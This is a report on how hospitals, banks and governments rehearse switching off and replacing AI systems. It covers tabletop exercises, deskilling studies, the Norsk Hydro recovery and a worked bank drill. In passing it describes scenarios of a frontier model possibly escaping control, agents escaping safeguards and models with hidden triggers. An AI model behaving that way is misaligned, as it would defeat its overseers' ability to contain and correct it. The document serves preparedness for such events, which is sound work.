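CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two of the earliest exercises. According to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), the first took place on 13 June 2024. CISA reports that more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. They worked through an invented cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks described the scenario as "the compromise of a critical AI system".

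CISA did not reveal the scenario at the time, which is normal for a tabletop exercise. An official said only that the exercise explored current threats and how government and companies could share information about them, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA has since published the scenario on its website.

The first exercise brought together people who build, sell or protect AI systems. CISA's list of participants includes no hospital, bank or power company, so the players were poorly placed to judge how shutting off an AI system would affect patients or payments. The second exercise, in September 2024, was set in financial services and partly filled this gap. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes it as a test of a draft playbook with AI companies and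 infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations.

Two of CISA's four objectives for the exercises concern sharing information. The other two are closer to rehearsing the removal of an AI system, because they cover how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages and where their response plans need improving. But participants had little time to discuss these. If all 50 experts had joined one discussion, four hours would have given each of them less than five minutes to speak, which is enough to establish who should call whom but far too little to trace everything a compromised agent could reach.

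### What the playbook covers

CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains what companies can voluntarily report to CISA about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and what CISA may do with the reports. It covers very little besides information sharing. A bank that followed the playbook would warn the right people but would still need its own plan for stopping the system, screening payments without it and choosing a replacement.

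Sharing information is still worth practising, because it can greatly shorten detection when many organisations use the same model. Suppose $n$ hospitals use a compromised model, and each has a probability $p$ of noticing the problem on any given day, independently of the others. A hospital that relies on its own staff waits $1/p$ days on average. If the first hospital to notice tells the rest, the average wait is

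$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^n}.$$

With 20 hospitals and a 5% chance each, the wait falls from 20 days to about a day and a half. (A hidden trigger that has not yet occurred anywhere would defeat all 20 hospitals equally.)

False alarms spread in the same way. If each hospital wrongly suspects the model on 1% of days, at least one of the 20 will raise a false alarm on about 18% of days, or more than once a week. The group therefore has to agree how much evidence one member needs before the others act on its warning. A tabletop exercise suits this question well, since the answer depends on judgement and on how much disruption each hospital can bear.

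Faster warnings also make switching to fallbacks harder, because all the hospitals then need to do it on the same morning. An exercise that ends when everyone has received the warning does not test this.

### A model that may have escaped control

The CISA exercises concerned an attack, but players in a simulation held by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did not know at first what they were dealing with. The simulation took place in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, and then indications that China might have developed artificial general intelligence,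 meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the system, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. Including verification strengthens the scenario, because hesitation over whether a system is misaligned could take up most of the time available.

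The roles the Institute names are all government roles. Officials can ask a lab to stop a model, but the lab's engineers have to stop it, and they are the ones who know whether copies are running elsewhere. A player representing the engineers could have made the officials' decision harder by telling the CIA that containment would take two days, or that it would also cut off several thousand business customers.

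The signs of foreign interference might also have led players to argue about who was responsible. That question matters to a government, which would treat an accident quite differently from an attack. An operator of critical infrastructure has less reason to wait for the answer, because in either case its first steps are to cut the system's connections, preserve the logs and start the fallback.

One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that any plan could cover them all. He may be right about governments, whose choices depend heavily on the cause of the crisis. But a power company can write a plan without specifying the cause, because it needs the same credentials list, telephone numbers and trained staff whether its model is faulty, hacked or withdrawn by a court.

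*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of exercises by the research organisation RAND. After a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. These priorities draw on the experience of handling a simulated emergency, but they do not show that a plan would work. More resilient infrastructure matters too, because a plan is of limited use to an operator whose service cannot run without the AI.

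### Working without AI

The "AI Interrupted" exercises came closest to covering what happens after the AI stops. The Global Resilience Federation, an American group that helps industries share information about threats, ran them online through its Business Resilience Council on 2 April and 24 June 2026. Each was scheduled for three hours and intended for people working in cybersecurity, IT, risk, AI and operations. Council members wrote the scenario.

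The April session, which a Holland & Knight attorney helped to lead, was meant to show how a disruptive, AI-driven event would affect core business work, according to the law firm's notice, *AI Interrupted* (2026). Global Resilience Federation's *AI Interrupted* (2026) lists aims for the June session, including finding where firms depend on AI, where they have adopted it faster than their policies allow for, and which controls would fail if someone misused the AI or it stopped working. Participants would also test their "minimum viable service levels". The announcement describes the session's aims and does not report how many firms could meet those levels.

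A minimum service level is the least a firm must keep delivering during a disruption. It supplements an impact tolerance, which is mainly a time limit. A hospital might decide that during an AI outage nurses must assess every emergency patient within 15 minutes, while letters to family doctors can wait a week. Managers then know where to send the available staff.

The minimum may itself depend on the missing AI, though. Suppose an AI system handles an insurer's 2,000 claims a day. The insurer decides that without the AI it will pay only the urgent tenth, such as claims from families whose homes have burned down. Its staff can manage those 200 claims a day. But if the AI also sorted urgent claims from the rest, somebody now has to open all 2,000 to find the 200. At three minutes each, this takes 100 hours a day, or more than twelve people working full time, before anyone has paid a claim.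 A claims handler would probably point this out within minutes, but executives and security specialists on their own could easily miss it.

The Federation planned an online discussion led by a panel, in which participants would send in answers for the organisers to combine. In this format, someone who joins alone can come away with good questions, but cannot find out from the exercise that an absent colleague believes the power to order a shutdown is their own. A firm would get more from the same three hours if it sent everyone who would have to take part in that decision.

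If the organisers asked the same questions every year, such as how long each firm could run without its most important AI system and when it had last tried to do so, they would learn from the combined answers whether firms were becoming better prepared. Firms that volunteer for such an event are probably more worried about AI than most, so the results would overstate how well prepared the economy as a whole is.

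### AI in the attacker's hands

In most financial exercises, the attackers are the ones using AI. FS-ISAC (2024), which shares threat warnings among financial firms, invited its members to a half-day exercise on 27 October 2024. In the scenario, attackers used deepfakes and trading algorithms to make the public doubt the safety of the financial system, which could lead to bank runs. The firms had to respond to a loss of confidence, and switching off their own AI would not have helped.

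The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates policy on cyberattacks against the financial sector, ran a similar exercise on 18 May 2026, simulating a large attack across all seven countries. The Bank of Canada (2026) reports that finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part and tested improvements based on earlier exercises. The group also decided to hold such exercises more often. The report does not mention AI in the scenario.

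Five months later, on 16 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that G7 ministers had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models. Citing Reuters, Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that the exercises will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how financial authorities respond. The authorities will use the results to revise their crisis manuals, and private firms may join if the scenario calls for them. Officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

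The official statement was vaguer. *G7*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor, quotes the French presidency of the G7 as saying that ministers had discussed how frontier AI affects cyber risk and how to improve their preparedness. Radiocor treats this as partial confirmation of a Financial Times story that the drills were meant to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are. In such drills, officials would learn what an agent can do, whereas in the exercise Katayama described they would learn how well their own ministries respond.

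Finance ministers have good reason to begin with attackers. Colliander reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely had time to fix a weakness before someone exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. Hackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools also exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people in attacks on South Korean banks.

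But ministers are also the right people to rehearse the removal of a shared model, since no single bank can decide for the rest. Their scenario could be that banks in several countries use one developer's model for fraud screening, and the developer announces at noon that it no longer trusts the model. Supervisors would have to decide whether to order the banks to stop using it or let each bank choose, and whether to excuse banks that exceed their limits on disruption. If the remaining suppliers could not take on all the work, someone would also have to decide which customers they should serve first. Participants could discuss all these decisions in an afternoon without using a computer.

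According to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), Japan's Financial Services Agency was considering in July whether to use advanced AI models in drills on responding to cyberattacks at financial institutions. If a model played the attacker, the drill could be more demanding than a scripted one because the model could react to what the defenders did. The organisers would need a safe place to run the model and a reliable way to stop it, so they would have to prepare a small shutdown as part of the drill.

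What players can practise depends heavily on the part that the scenario gives to AI:

| Exercise | Role of AI | Closest it came to a removal |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, June and September 2024 | Target of an attack | Companies' response plans, alongside sharing information |
| FS-ISAC, October 2024 | Attacker's tool | Nothing announced |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Model possibly out of control | Verifying the problem and choosing how to contain it |
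| AI Interrupted, April and June 2026 | Source of a disruption | Keeping up a minimum service |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group, May 2026 | None announced | Nothing announced |
| G7 drills approved in October 2026 | Attacker's tool | Nothing announced |

None of the published aims mentions validating a replacement and moving the work to it, which took the Pentagon most of its seven months.

### Proposals for emergency plans

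Researchers have proposed some plans of the kind that RAND's participants wanted. Gruetzemacher's scheme of circuit-breakers and slower, deliberate measures is mainly for governments facing catastrophes. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is for developers that discover a danger in a model after releasing it. It describes how a developer can restrict certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its capabilities, forbid particular uses or shut it down completely.

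Partial measures are attractive for critical infrastructure because they keep some functions running. A developer could stop a model from operating other software while still letting it summarise documents, so a hospital that lost its AI agents could still use the model to summarise notes. But such measures need preparation. Anthropic found in June 2026 that a developer can single out one group of users only if it has already built a way to identify them.

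O'Brien, Ee and Williams also recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, have a team responsible for these corrections and agree with business customers in advance that corrections may happen. For a hospital or a bank, the agreement matters most, because managers whose contract provides for sudden withdrawal have been warned that they need a fallback. The proposal does not work for open-weight models, whose operators each need their own plan.

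Drills can improve a plan before anyone adopts it. CISA had infrastructure operators try out a draft of its playbook, and the G7 intends to revise its manuals after its exercises. Developers could go further at little cost. Software companies sometimes switch off an old service for an hour at an announced time before they retire it, so that customers who still depend on it find out while they have time to act. An AI developer could do the same with a model for customers who volunteer. The test would be very short and announced in advance, but it would involve a real service and real work.

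### What a discussion can find

The main argument for tabletop exercises is that they are cheap enough that people will hold them. CISA's first exercise took about 200 hours of experts' time, plus travel and preparation, and AI Interrupted was free to join in June. Live drills like those on Plum Island cost far more. An operator can afford to repeat a tabletop whenever managers change jobs or the AI takes on new work.

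It also helps expose unclear authority. A facilitator who asks a hospital's managers "Who gives the order?" may hear two different answers within a minute, and the hospital can fix the problem the same day. Knight Capital's engineers lacked this kind of guidance, which a conversation in July 2012 could have supplied.

The main criticism is that players assume the technical steps work. Someone says "we revoke the agent's credentials", the facilitator nods, and the story moves on. In a real removal, each such step can fail. If a removal has eight technical steps, and each independently works at the first attempt nine times out of ten, the chance that all eight do is

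$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

A team of quite competent engineers would encounter at least one failure in more than half of its removals of an AI system, while participants in a tabletop exercise would encounter none. The participants may also leave more confident than they arrived.

Weak plans make this worse. Colliander reports that in May 2026 Sweden's financial regulator reviewed 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues and found that many did not meet DORA's requirements. The problems included shortcomings in continuity, crisis and recovery plans. Executives from such a firm could follow their plan perfectly in a discussion exercise without learning whether they could restore their systems from backups.

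A facilitator can discourage teams from assuming that every technical step will work by making some steps fail. For example, the facilitator can roll a ten-sided die whenever a team says it has completed a technical step, and announce that the step failed if the die lands on one. The team then has to decide whether to wait, try another route or accept the risk, as it would in a real emergency. An even better method is to ask when somebody last carried out the step and how long it took. If nobody knows, the team should record the time as "unknown" instead of assuming a figure such as twenty minutes.

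Even with these methods, a discussion can draw only on what its participants know. It can reveal that two of them disagree, or that one knows something the others need, but not that they have all forgotten a connection to the AI system. No meeting could have shown that both of Portugal's black-start plants would fail at their first attempt, because the operators had no reason to expect it.

An operator can overcome this limit by adding one real task to the discussion. While the executives talk, an engineer in another room could revoke the credentials of a single low-risk agent, then report how long it took and what else stopped working. The executives would have to use that time in their scenario, even if they had allowed ten minutes and it took four hours.

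## Whether people can take the work back

An operator that switches off an AI system usually falls back on its own staff. Ukraine's electricity companies were able to rely on their staff in 2015 because they still had crews who could close breakers by hand. Other operators may find that their staff have lost a skill they stopped using, that the people who had it have left, or that there is more work than any realistic number of people could do. The most direct evidence on fading skill comes from medicine.

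### Four Polish endoscopy centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after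 the AI arrived because the doctors were still getting used to it.

| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

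Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to prompts from AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without them. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Their own study did not measure attention. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who conducted the study.

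The main objection is that something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

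Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. This may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the falls were uneven, but it doesn't explain well why detection fell at all four centres.

The results from examinations with the AI on do not fit the deskilling explanation well. If the doctors had only come to depend on the AI, having it should have brought detection back to at least 28.4%, but they found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations. The shortfall might be chance. A change in the patients or the workload could also explain it.

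### Results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory test but is less established than adenoma detection. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

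The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after losing it. But they were still learning throughout, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

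AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

The two studies also measured different situations, because the Polish doctors kept using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once the AI has gone. Even if it does, a hospital that removes its AI for good still has to get through the first week. The Polish doctors on a day without AI are the closer match for that week, since the Norwegian figures average over months of work, which would hide a short dip.

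Other results are mildly reassuring. A Japanese study that followed doctors for three years found no decline in their detection without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this result, but ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study.

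So it is not established that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. An operator should still take the possibility seriously, because these doctors always did the whole examination themselves, with or without AI prompts. A bank analyst who only approves an AI's drafts gets far less practice at the underlying work and might lose more skill.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airlines faced this problem decades earlier. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, removing the automation piece by piece. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with the autopilot and steering guidance both switched off.

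They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Six did not fly the published heading after breaking off a landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and disabled the usual warning. All 16 said something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude.

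The pilots whose minds wandered most made the most navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer handled it. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from automation.

Later work is less reassuring about hand-flying. Replying in print to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, three of the Polish study's authors cited a 2016 paper, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills too. (In the same reply they called their own study "hypothesis-generating".)

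If other workers lose skills in the same way pilots do, managers may see staff handle routine tasks well and wrongly conclude that they can take the work back. A nurse who has relied on an AI to rank emergency patients will still take blood pressure well, but may be slow to decide which of twenty patients to see first. The bank's analysts will remember how to block a payment but may have forgotten how to investigate one.

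### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, struck the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. The company shut down its network and servers to stop the ransomware spreading. The attack did not involve AI, but it forced people in 40 countries to take back work from computers overnight. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, the company's head of communications, compares the result to throwing out every computer and mobile phone and trying to carry on for six to eight weeks.

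The company's power stations ran normally because Norwegian rules required hydropower systems to be separate from the shared computers. The smelters also kept up normal production, but with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium parts to order for more than 30,000 customers, was hit hardest. Many of its machines could still run, but staff had lost the order books and customer lists they needed to know what to make.

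Output there recovered as follows, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22*, its notices of 26 and 28 March, and BreachExchange's *Norsk Hydro's production near normal after cyber attack*.

| Date in 2019 | Three extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | About 50% of normal for all four units together | |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
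| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | About 90% | About 75% |

Most output was back within three weeks, but staff were still using workarounds. Hydro (2019) reported that operations had "largely returned to normal" only at the end of June, more than three months after the attack. Hydro puts the total cost at about 800 million kroner, over $90 million at the time. Its early estimate for the first week was 300 to 350 million kroner, so a better fallback in the first few days would have saved a lot of money.

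Printed records made a large difference. At a plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the computer system printed every order each Monday and kept the printouts in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the printouts were only hours old and the plant carried on almost as usual. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* reports that a team in Hamburg had printed its lists of 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan. Staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for customer details.

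Some of Norsk Hydro's machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back to help. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article for Microsoft, which assisted in the recovery, reports that they volunteered. Newspapers credited the pensioners with saving the company. Molland would not go that far, but says Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it makes sense to put some manual controls back.

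A bank could cheaply create its own version of the ring binder by saving its queue of payments every hour to a computer that the AI can't reach. Finding an equivalent of the retired workers would be harder, because people who lost their jobs to an AI system will mostly have found other work and may not want to help. They would also need new accounts and access rights while the bank is trying to revoke access.

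### What a drill can reveal

Hydro had practised for a cyberattack, but Molland says it had not imagined one on this scale. A much smaller test, in which one shift runs one machine by hand for an hour, could have shown Hydro which machines nobody could run that way. The same test works for an AI system, provided the organiser picks staff from the rota at random instead of letting managers send their best people.

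A drill shows whether there is too much work for the staff only if they face the full load, but the operator can usually work this out beforehand by dividing the workload by what one person can handle. Hiring won't help with work that is too fast for people, such as controlling a grid battery. For slower work, a reduced service is sometimes enough. Hydro could run at half its normal output and deliver late, but an emergency department can't.

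Faded skill is the hardest to detect, because the work still gets done and looks normal. A doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't know it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a hospital needs about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases before the change and the same number after it. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, that is about 820 examinations each time. A one-day drill could not come close.

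The number is so large partly because most patients have no adenoma to find. The hospital could instead show its doctors recordings that all contain one. Suppose they used to spot 90% of these and now spot 71%, the same proportional fall as in Poland. The formula then gives about 65 recordings for each test, which several doctors could share in an afternoon. A bank could do the same with old payments it knows were fraudulent. The first test has to take place before the AI arrives, to give a baseline for later scores.

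### How often staff need to practise

Nobody has established how often people need to practise work that an AI normally does, but aviation offers a rough guide. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, then kept them from flying for four months. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot carrying no passengers may still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

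Many people recommend regular work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling such sessions for doctors and keeping separate records of how well they perform with and without AI. They consider some shift in skills harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or gives misleading output.

The Polish study casts doubt on this advice. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than any hospital would schedule, yet their detection rate fell. Either something else caused the fall or frequent practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice may do little if nobody tells the doctors what they missed.

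What people rehearse also matters. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled simulated faults no better than those who had not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

For work that depends on judgement, a marked test every three months would be a sensible starting point, since pilots got noticeably worse within four months. Each test should use new cases, and staff should see their mistakes afterwards. If scores hold steady for a year, the operator can test less often.

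## A removal drill worked through with numbers

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said banks were limiting how long AI agents can work, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and making backup plans in case they have to shut one down. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) describes the largest banks' broader plans for protecting accounts, reassuring customers and staying open after a large AI-related attack.

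This example uses an invented bank and invented figures to show how a drill might test such a plan. The bank's software flags 500 payments an hour as possible fraud, day and night. An AI agent releases or blocks 450 of them, and staff do the same for the other 50. The bank's impact tolerance is that no payment may wait more than 24 hours.

### How the queue grows

When the bank removes the agent, the staff on duty carry on at 50 payments an hour. After four hours, recalled colleagues raise the rate to 200 an hour. Two hours later, older software raises it to 400. Everyone takes payments in the order they arrived.

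| Hours since removal | Payments in the queue | Wait for a payment arriving then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,800 | 5.5 hours |
| 6 | 2,400 | 6 hours |
| 24 | 4,200 | 10.5 hours |
| 78 | 9,600 | 24 hours |
| 168 (one week) | 18,600 | 46.5 hours |
| 336 (two weeks) | 35,400 | 88.5 hours |

From hour 6 the queue grows by 100 payments an hour, so a payment that arrives $t$ hours after the removal waits

$$w(t)=\frac{2{,}400+100\,(t-6)}{400}\ \text{hours}.$$

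The wait exceeds the bank's 24-hour limit for payments that arrive after hour 78. The payment that arrives at hour 78 leaves the queue at hour 102, so the bank has about four and a quarter days to bring in a replacement before it breaks the limit. The Pentagon needed months to get replacements for Claude approved.

A one-day drill would pass easily because no payment would be delayed for even half the permitted time, but a two-week removal would fail badly.

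The bank can find this out in a day if it also measures how fast the queue is growing. By hour 6 every part of the fallback is running and the queue is still getting longer, so it will eventually exceed any limit. A better pass mark would be that the queue stops growing once the whole fallback is running. One day is still too short to show whether staff can keep up 400 an hour after their third night shift.

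Closing the gap with more analysts would be expensive. If an analyst needs six minutes for each payment, handling another 100 payments an hour requires ten more analysts on duty around the clock, which means 42 people working 40 hours a week. Improving the older software may well be cheaper.

### Rechecking two weeks of decisions

The bank also has to recheck what the agent did. If investigators think the fault began 14 days before the removal, the look-back review covers

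$$450\times 24\times 14=151{,}200$$

payments. At 200 an hour that is 756 hours of work, or more than a month without a break, and the people who would do it are already busy with new payments. If they all moved to the review at hour 6, only the older software would be left to deal with the queue, and payments that arrived after hour 14 would miss the limit. If half of them moved, the limit would hold for payments arriving up to hour 30, but the review would take nine weeks.

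The bank could start by checking 3,000 randomly chosen payments, which takes 15 hours. If all of them are correct, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about one in a thousand payments is wrong, or about 150 over the two weeks. That is good evidence against a widespread fault. But the sample would probably miss a thief who had diverted five large payments, so staff should also check every large payment and every payment to a new recipient.

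A drill can test the assumed review speed by timing analysts on a hundred old decisions. If each decision takes 18 minutes because the analyst has to reconstruct what the agent saw, the full review will take more than three months.

### Discussion, copied payments or real ones

The bank could hold a tabletop exercise, have staff work on copies of payments, or remove the agent from part of the real traffic.

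| | Tabletop exercise | Trial on copied payments | Live removal for a tenth of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do | Talk through the removal | Settle copies while the agent decides the real cases | Settle real payments that the agent can no longer touch |
| Best at revealing | Confusion over who decides | Speed and accuracy at full volume | Forgotten connections |
| Likely to miss | Technical failures | Whether the bank can really cut the agent off | Problems that appear only at full load |
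| Main risk | False confidence | Copies getting into the live system | Late payments and missed fraud |

The queue calculation above is simple enough to do in a tabletop exercise, but the participants would still be guessing how many payments recalled staff can settle in an hour.

With copied payments, the bank can replace those guesses with measurements. This would be a kind of functional exercise, which JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise* describes as people practising for an emergency by performing their duties. The bank can use the full 500 payments an hour without delaying a customer. It can also load 9,600 copies into the queue at the start, so that staff face on the first morning the backlog they would otherwise face after three days. The organisers need to keep the copies separate from live systems, as Knight Capital's botched recovery test showed.

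*Weathering the Unexpected*, an article about Google's annual disaster drills, recommends a separate environment for untried tests, but warns that the environment's settings can make the results less realistic. Google therefore breaks live systems too. In one drill it shut down a data centre to simulate an earthquake near its headquarters. Some teams had planned to move their services to their workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters as well, and the outage locked most teams out of their workstations.

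Bankers disagree more about when live tests are safe than about whether they are valuable. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told Crosman that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". In the same article, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, pointed out that pulling an AI out of payments without a fallback is itself an incident. He recommended controls that slow or restrict an agent before stopping it. A bank can also use such controls to run a live trial on part of its traffic.

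Netflix has done this with ordinary software. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that makes one internal service fail for a random 1% of users and compares them with another 1% whose service still works. Trials running at the same time may together affect at most 5% of traffic in any region. They run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work, and stop automatically if too many users are affected. Some trials showed that a service was more important to the business than its owners had intended.

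The bank should make one change to the Netflix design and use 10% of its flagged payments instead of 1%. Netflix can learn a lot from 1% of its users, but 1% of this bank's flagged payments is five an hour. Using 10% gives a more useful queue of 50 an hour.

The bank should also scale the fallback in proportion to the trial, as Netflix does when it gives each 1% of users a group of servers 1% of the normal size. A tenth of the payments should get only a tenth of the fallback, enough to clear 5 payments an hour at first, then 20, then 40. If the whole recalled team worked on the trial payments, it would clear them easily and the bank would learn nothing about a full removal.

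Small trials can miss problems. Basiri and colleagues note that if one rare brand of television stopped working altogether, the overall figures would probably not show it. The bank's overall figures could likewise hide a problem with house purchases. A trial may also simulate the wrong kind of failure. One Netflix trial showed that the system coped when a particular service returned errors. In a later incident, the service's servers were missing from the company's internal directory, a failure the trial had not covered. An agent that stops answering is easier to handle than one that keeps sending wrong answers, so the bank should rehearse both.

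### The schedule

*Chaos Engineering (2017)*, an earlier Netflix paper, recommends choosing a measure of normal behaviour, predicting that it will hold during a failure, and then trying to disprove the prediction. Here the bank predicts that the queue will stop growing once the fallback is complete, but if its other estimates are right, the drill will show the queue still growing after that point.

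The bank first runs the tabletop exercise and the trial on copies. For the live trial, it gives the agent separate credentials for a random tenth of flagged payments, so that engineers can revoke the agent's access to those payments without affecting the rest.

| When | What happens | What the bank measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | The risk committee sets the limits, and engineers practise giving the agent its work back | Time to reverse the removal |
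| Start | The drill controller shows the duty manager signs of a fault, at a time nobody on shift knows | Time until the order to stop |
| Hour 0 | Engineers cut the agent off from the trial payments and save the evidence | Time until the last credential stops working |
| Hours 0–4 | Staff settle 5 payments an hour while engineers look for scheduled tasks | Share of planted items found |
| Hours 4–6 | Recalled staff raise the total to 20 an hour | How many come, and how quickly |
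| From hour 6 | Older software raises the total to 40 an hour | Growth of the queue, and errors |
| Hour 12 | Other analysts recheck 100 of the agent's old decisions | Minutes per decision |
| About hour 30 | The queue reaches its limit and the agent resumes work | Time to clear the queue |
| Until finished | A separate team validates a replacement, which then takes over the trial payments | Total time, compared with 102 hours |

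**Ordering the stop.** The duty manager should be able to give the order alone. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives a sample division of duties. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, lawyers advise, and the communications team is told. At this bank, lawyers who are not immediately available should advise afterwards, because each hour of waiting in a full removal adds 450 decisions to the look-back review, or more than two hours' work for the whole team.

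The controller should also tell the bank's best payments engineer to stay out of the drill, as Google does with important staff and managers in some of its own. In Google's first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the call and discovered that the line could hold only 40.

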